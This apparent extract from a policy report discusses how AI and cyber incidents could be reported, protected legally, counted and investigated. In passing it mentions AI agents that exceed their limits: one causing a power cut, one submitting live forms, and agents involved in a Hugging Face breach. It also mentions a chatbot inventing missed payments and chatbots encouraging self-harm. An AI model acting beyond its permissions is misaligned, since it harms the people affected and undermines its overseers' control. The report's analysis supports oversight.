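With a single form for all AI and cyber incidents, companies would have only one form to learn, and authorities could exchange reports without converting them. The OECD warns that aligning national schemes after countries have built them would be costly and inefficient, and the overlapping US cyber forms support that warning.

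But a universal form would be long, because it would need the OECD's or ISO's elements, fields about cyberattacks, and whatever each sector requires, such as the number of customers without power or a patient's diagnosis. Most reporters would leave most of it empty. Agarwal and Nene argue that general categories miss important details in essential sectors, but sector-specific categories are often irrelevant in other sectors. A hospital, for example, has no use for their category of faulty smart meters.

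A small shared core of fields, with annexes, would be easier to use. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and found only six compatible fields: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. These fields are a poor basis for analysis but a reasonable start for the core. Adding the date of detection, the system's version, the type and extent of harm, and the reporter's contact details would bring the core to about ten fields, few enough to complete on the first day.

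For the power cut, the company would attach an AI annex covering the agent's instructions, permissions, autonomy and safeguards, and an electricity annex covering the equipment and customers affected. It would also complete a cyber annex because it could not rule out an attack at first, then mark the attack as ruled out after hour 30. An employer with a biased hiring tool would complete the core, the AI annex and an employment annex, and would not have to answer questions about malware.

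Under this arrangement, a company might choose the wrong annex early on, and sectors might add fields that duplicate the core under different names. An online form could reduce the first problem by showing sections according to the reporter's answers, including "don't know". Somebody would also need to maintain the core and refuse duplicate fields. ISO is the natural candidate to maintain the AI elements, but its procedures are too slow for lists of attack techniques, which change much faster.

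ETSI's plan for a common container and a security container is close to this design, as is Garris's idea of a standard that complements other forms. Neither has been tested on an incident that several authorities need to hear about. A realistic trial would be to have a few utilities and regulators report the same fictional power cut, and see whether their reports agree on the cause, the severity and the agent's autonomy.

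Totals will not be comparable, even with identical forms, if organisations report different events. For example, AIAAIC has an entry about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which Agarwal and Nene do not consider an AI incident because no AI application caused the smog. The core should therefore include the definition or law under which the company is reporting. An analyst could then count the power cut as a control incident and as a NIS2 incident without adding the two together.

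## Getting candid reports and learning from them

Even a well-designed form is useful only if organisations fill it in candidly, and they have reasons not to. Suppose the bank whose chatbot invented missed mortgage payments has fixed the fault. A frank report would cost it $50,000 in staff and legal time and save ten other banks $20,000 each. The total savings would be four times the cost, but the bank that wrote the report would gain almost nothing.

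Reporting could also hurt the bank. A customer's lawyer could use the report as evidence, a regulator could treat it as an admission, and a rival could show it to the bank's clients. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting. Some firms also keep fewer records so that a court will have less to demand, which leaves their engineers with less to learn from.

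### How much goes unreported

Health care has some of the clearest figures on unreported harm, because outsiders can look for harm and then check whether the hospital recorded it. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) did this for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events, and 49% of these were missing from their incident reporting and surveillance systems. TechTarget gives the figure from the inspector general's 2012 study as 86%, so hospitals have improved.

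Hospitals also failed to file most of the required outside reports on harm they had recorded. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required reports for 15 of 94 recorded events, and hospitals filed only five. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise rate. Unreported harm and unrecorded harm need different remedies. Legal protection may persuade a hospital to send in a report it already has, but it can't help with harm that staff never recognised or wrote down.

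In cybersecurity, Tech Monitor describes a survey by Bitdefender, which sells security products, of 1,200 IT and security professionals in six countries. Of these, 57.6% said they had faced pressure to keep quiet about a breach they thought their organisation should report. The share was 73.8% in the United States and 35.4% in France. The survey did not measure how many breaches stayed secret.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

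On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

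The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA has no power to punish pilots. A pilot's report includes a strip with the pilot's name, which NASA returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. Analysts remove other identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) commits the agency not to seek these reports or use them for enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents.

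Pilots also get something in return. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days

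According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports in total and has issued over 8,150 safety alerts from them, or roughly one for every 280 reports. A similar system for AI would therefore need expert readers as much as a reporting form. NASA says the reports helped shape the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

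Copying the system has proved difficult. NASA runs a similar one for railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. Developers compete hard and guard their technical data, and almost none of their workers belong to unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. The incentive is also hard to copy, since AI engineers have no equivalent of a pilot's certificate to protect. An engineer who reports a mistake is more likely to fear losing their job, and a regulator's promise would not remove that fear.

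### Legal protection for shared information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that warn each other about cyberattacks. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving these warnings, as long as the companies followed the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) adds that sharing does not expose companies to antitrust liability, and that the public cannot obtain the information through disclosure laws. Companies must remove personal information before sharing a warning.

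The Act's future is uncertain. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November until the end of January, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that Congress renewed it again in February 2026. A further extension runs only to 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the Act for ten more years. Only the House version of the bill included the renewal.

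Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also restricts government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Starks notes that a possible change in committee leadership could improve the Act's chances in 2027, but the Act expires before then. Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that share cyber intelligence, told Roll Call that existing exchanges had changed little, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones. If his impression is right, the uncertainty matters more for AI, where most exchanges have yet to start.

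The Act does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks its definitions already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Even with that change, the Act would cover only attacks, so a company that warned others about its own agent submitting live forms would probably have no protection.

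CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incident reporting, protects the reports that companies send to CISA. Regulators may not penalise a company based on information they obtained only from its report, unless they accept such reports in place of the ones they require themselves. The public cannot request the reports, and courts cannot admit as evidence either the reports or any drafts and messages that the company created solely to prepare them.

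CISA can subpoena a company that does not report when required, and may pass the company's answers to regulators or prosecutors. A company is therefore better off reporting before it is forced to. But the final rule on this duty has not been issued, and it may not cover an AI agent that exceeds its limits.

### Safe harbours and negligence

Confidentiality protects a report, while a safe harbour can also reduce the penalty for the event itself, as the FAA's waiver does. GovAI has recommended piloting safe harbours for AI incidents. Some evidence suggests that protection encourages reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports, although people do not always do what they say they would.

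The main objection to protecting those who report incidents is that it can shield negligence. A developer might give an agent careless instructions, test it on the live internet, and file a report when it harms someone, leaving the victim to deal with the consequences.

Supporters can reply that a law can protect a report without excusing the conduct it describes. Under CIRCIA, ordinary logs and emails remain available to a court, because the protection covers only material created solely for the report. The FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. The 10-day reporting deadline runs from when the pilot knew of the violation or "should have been aware" of it, so a pilot cannot extend it by choosing not to find out.

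Under a similar rule for AI, protection for the false tip to the Philadelphia police would have depended on whether reasonable monitoring would have caught it sooner. The tip appears to have been inadvertent and caused no accident, but Anthropic took about 70 days to find it. Such a rule would give companies a reason to monitor well.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because access to a company's logs is little use to victims who don't know that anything happened, and a confidential report will not inform them. An AI safe harbour should therefore require the company to notify the people affected, and should reduce regulatory penalties without limiting claims for compensation.

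### Employees and closed exchanges

Whistleblower protection is meant for cases where an organisation knows about an incident and stays silent. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious safety risks and tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. The largest developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel. But the protection is narrow, and a tester who reported the false police tip might not qualify, because a single false tip is far from a catastrophic risk.

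The Frontier Model Forum instead limits who receives the information. Its members tell each other about threats to their models, weaknesses such as jailbreaks, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking. The Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, so a member can warn the other five without also telling a regulator, the press or a plaintiff's lawyer.

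That may be the quickest way to warn another laboratory, but companies outside the Forum may never hear the warning, and the public cannot check how much members share. The antitrust protection in the 2015 Act would cover a warning about an attack on a model, but perhaps not news that a competitor's model had become good at biology.

| Remedy | Who has protection | Protection from | Does it cover an AI failure with no attacker? |
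|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reporting system | The person who reports | Identification and most penalties for inadvertent violations | Only in aviation |
| 2015 Act | Companies that share cyber warnings | Lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing | Probably not |
| CIRCIA | Companies that report cyber incidents | Use of the report by regulators and courts | Unclear |
| AI safe harbour | Organisations that report | Some penalties for the event | Yes, if lawmakers write it that way |
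| Whistleblower protection in SB 53 | Some employees of frontier developers | Retaliation by the employer | Yes, if the danger is serious enough |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | Wider disclosure, in practice but not by law | In part |

### Combining reports from different people

An early proposal from CSET would combine three kinds of reporting to an independent outside body, because no single kind reaches everyone who knows about an incident. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate, easy way to report. A central authority would set minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its sector.

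CSET bases this on experience in other sectors. Voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved from voluntary standards towards mandates. But mandatory reporting covers only the organisations and events specified in law. If the law didn't cover the mortgage chatbot, a bank employee or a customer could still report the false messages voluntarily.

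Using several channels also makes it possible to estimate how many incidents all of them miss. Suppose companies report 60 incidents in a year, the public reports 40, and 12 appear in both sets. The companies then reported 30% of the incidents that the public reported. If they also reported 30% of all incidents, the total would be about 200. The true total would be higher if both groups tend to report the more dramatic incidents. Someone must also match reports of the same incident, which is another reason for a shared incident number.

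Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions and compare how nine American industries handle them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care.

| Dimension | Options | What the industries do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Few systems manage both |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers |
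| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Most systems do not take both safety and rights incidents |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm often go through the same system |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory rules mostly concern severe harm |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Mandatory company reports are usually open or confidential |
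| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Local systems often pass on only cases with wider lessons |

These choices affect each other. For example, anonymity encourages nervous employees to report, but it can prevent investigators from asking follow-up questions. Loopholes can also reduce reporting. When some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, companies stayed silent even if the thief had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

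Pesticide incident reporting may be a better model for general-purpose AI than aviation reporting. Many people handle pesticides, and the harm can occur far from the manufacturer, so farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments all contribute information. A system this complicated needs a simple way to submit reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. A bank customer who gets a strange message from a chatbot has no equivalent centre to call.

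### What public databases can show

One good report can reveal a hazard nobody had considered, and several can point to a common cause. Reports that arrive after a repair can show that it didn't work. Someone still has to investigate the reports, change the system and check the result. Wei and Heim consider this process immature in AI, partly because developers disclose too little about their systems.

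For now, most public evidence comes from two collections. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review each one. McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the database, says people and software share the work of classifying reports. The OECD's monitor searches the web for news of AI incidents and automatically sorts what it finds. Both collections depend heavily on what journalists cover, so they miss much of the harm that develops slowly or happens in private.

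The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025. This is a useful minimum, but an entry can describe one injury or thousands. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching incidents for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of that range came from two entries about whole platforms. The OECD monitor had 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

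### Why a rising count need not mean rising risk

The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often it causes harm, and how much of the harm someone reports. Suppose a chatbot becomes safer and more popular, and the press starts paying attention to it:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 4 million |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful answers per million conversations | 100 | 50 |
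| Share of harmful answers reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 |

Reports have quadrupled, although the risk in each conversation with the chatbot has halved. Total harm has still doubled, so a regulator would have reason to act.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure (the opportunity for harm to occur) separately and comparing how fast each has grown. They call the trend "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. They don't classify the trend when the evidence is too weak.

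They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%, so they classified the trend as mitigating. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave that classification a probability of 58.6%, against 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for no classification.

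Even that may be too confident, because the fall in the harmful share comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every chatbot. Those tests used especially challenging conversations, so the share in ordinary ones may be much lower. The method is still better than a raw count because readers can see these assumptions and replace them. It works less well for deliberate harm, and could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not publish how often they try and fail.

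### Independent investigation

Better statistics would not explain why a particular incident happened, and a company's own account covers only what the company knows and chooses to examine. After the TWA crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, discovered the other airline's near miss. TWA could have investigated its own crew thoroughly without learning that the approach had already misled another crew.

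Evidence about an AI incident can be similarly spread across organisations. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had the records of its agents, and Hugging Face had evidence from its servers. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour independently, but within limits agreed with OpenAI. An investigator with legal powers could have obtained evidence from both companies and examined the safeguards as well.

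The NTSB has no regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim think this helps it win cooperation. It also lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in investigations. Companies have a reason to help because they gain access to the findings. CSET recommends a similar independent agency for significant AI incidents. Such an agency would need the power to obtain logs and test the model, and staff who understand both.

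Existing bodies have only some of this. NIST has technical expertise but cannot compel companies to hand over evidence. CISA has subpoena powers under CIRCIA, but these concern cyber incidents, and Daniel told Roll Call that the agency now issues fewer alerts because of cuts to staff and funding. A state attorney general can demand documents, but people tend to say less to someone who may sue their employer. Private evaluators know the models well but depend on the company for access.

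A new agency could start with the government's own AI systems. McGregor points out that governments use AI extensively and so have a direct interest in collecting data on its failures. Governments could require access to logs and models in their purchasing contracts, which would let investigators gain experience before a law gave them power over private companies.
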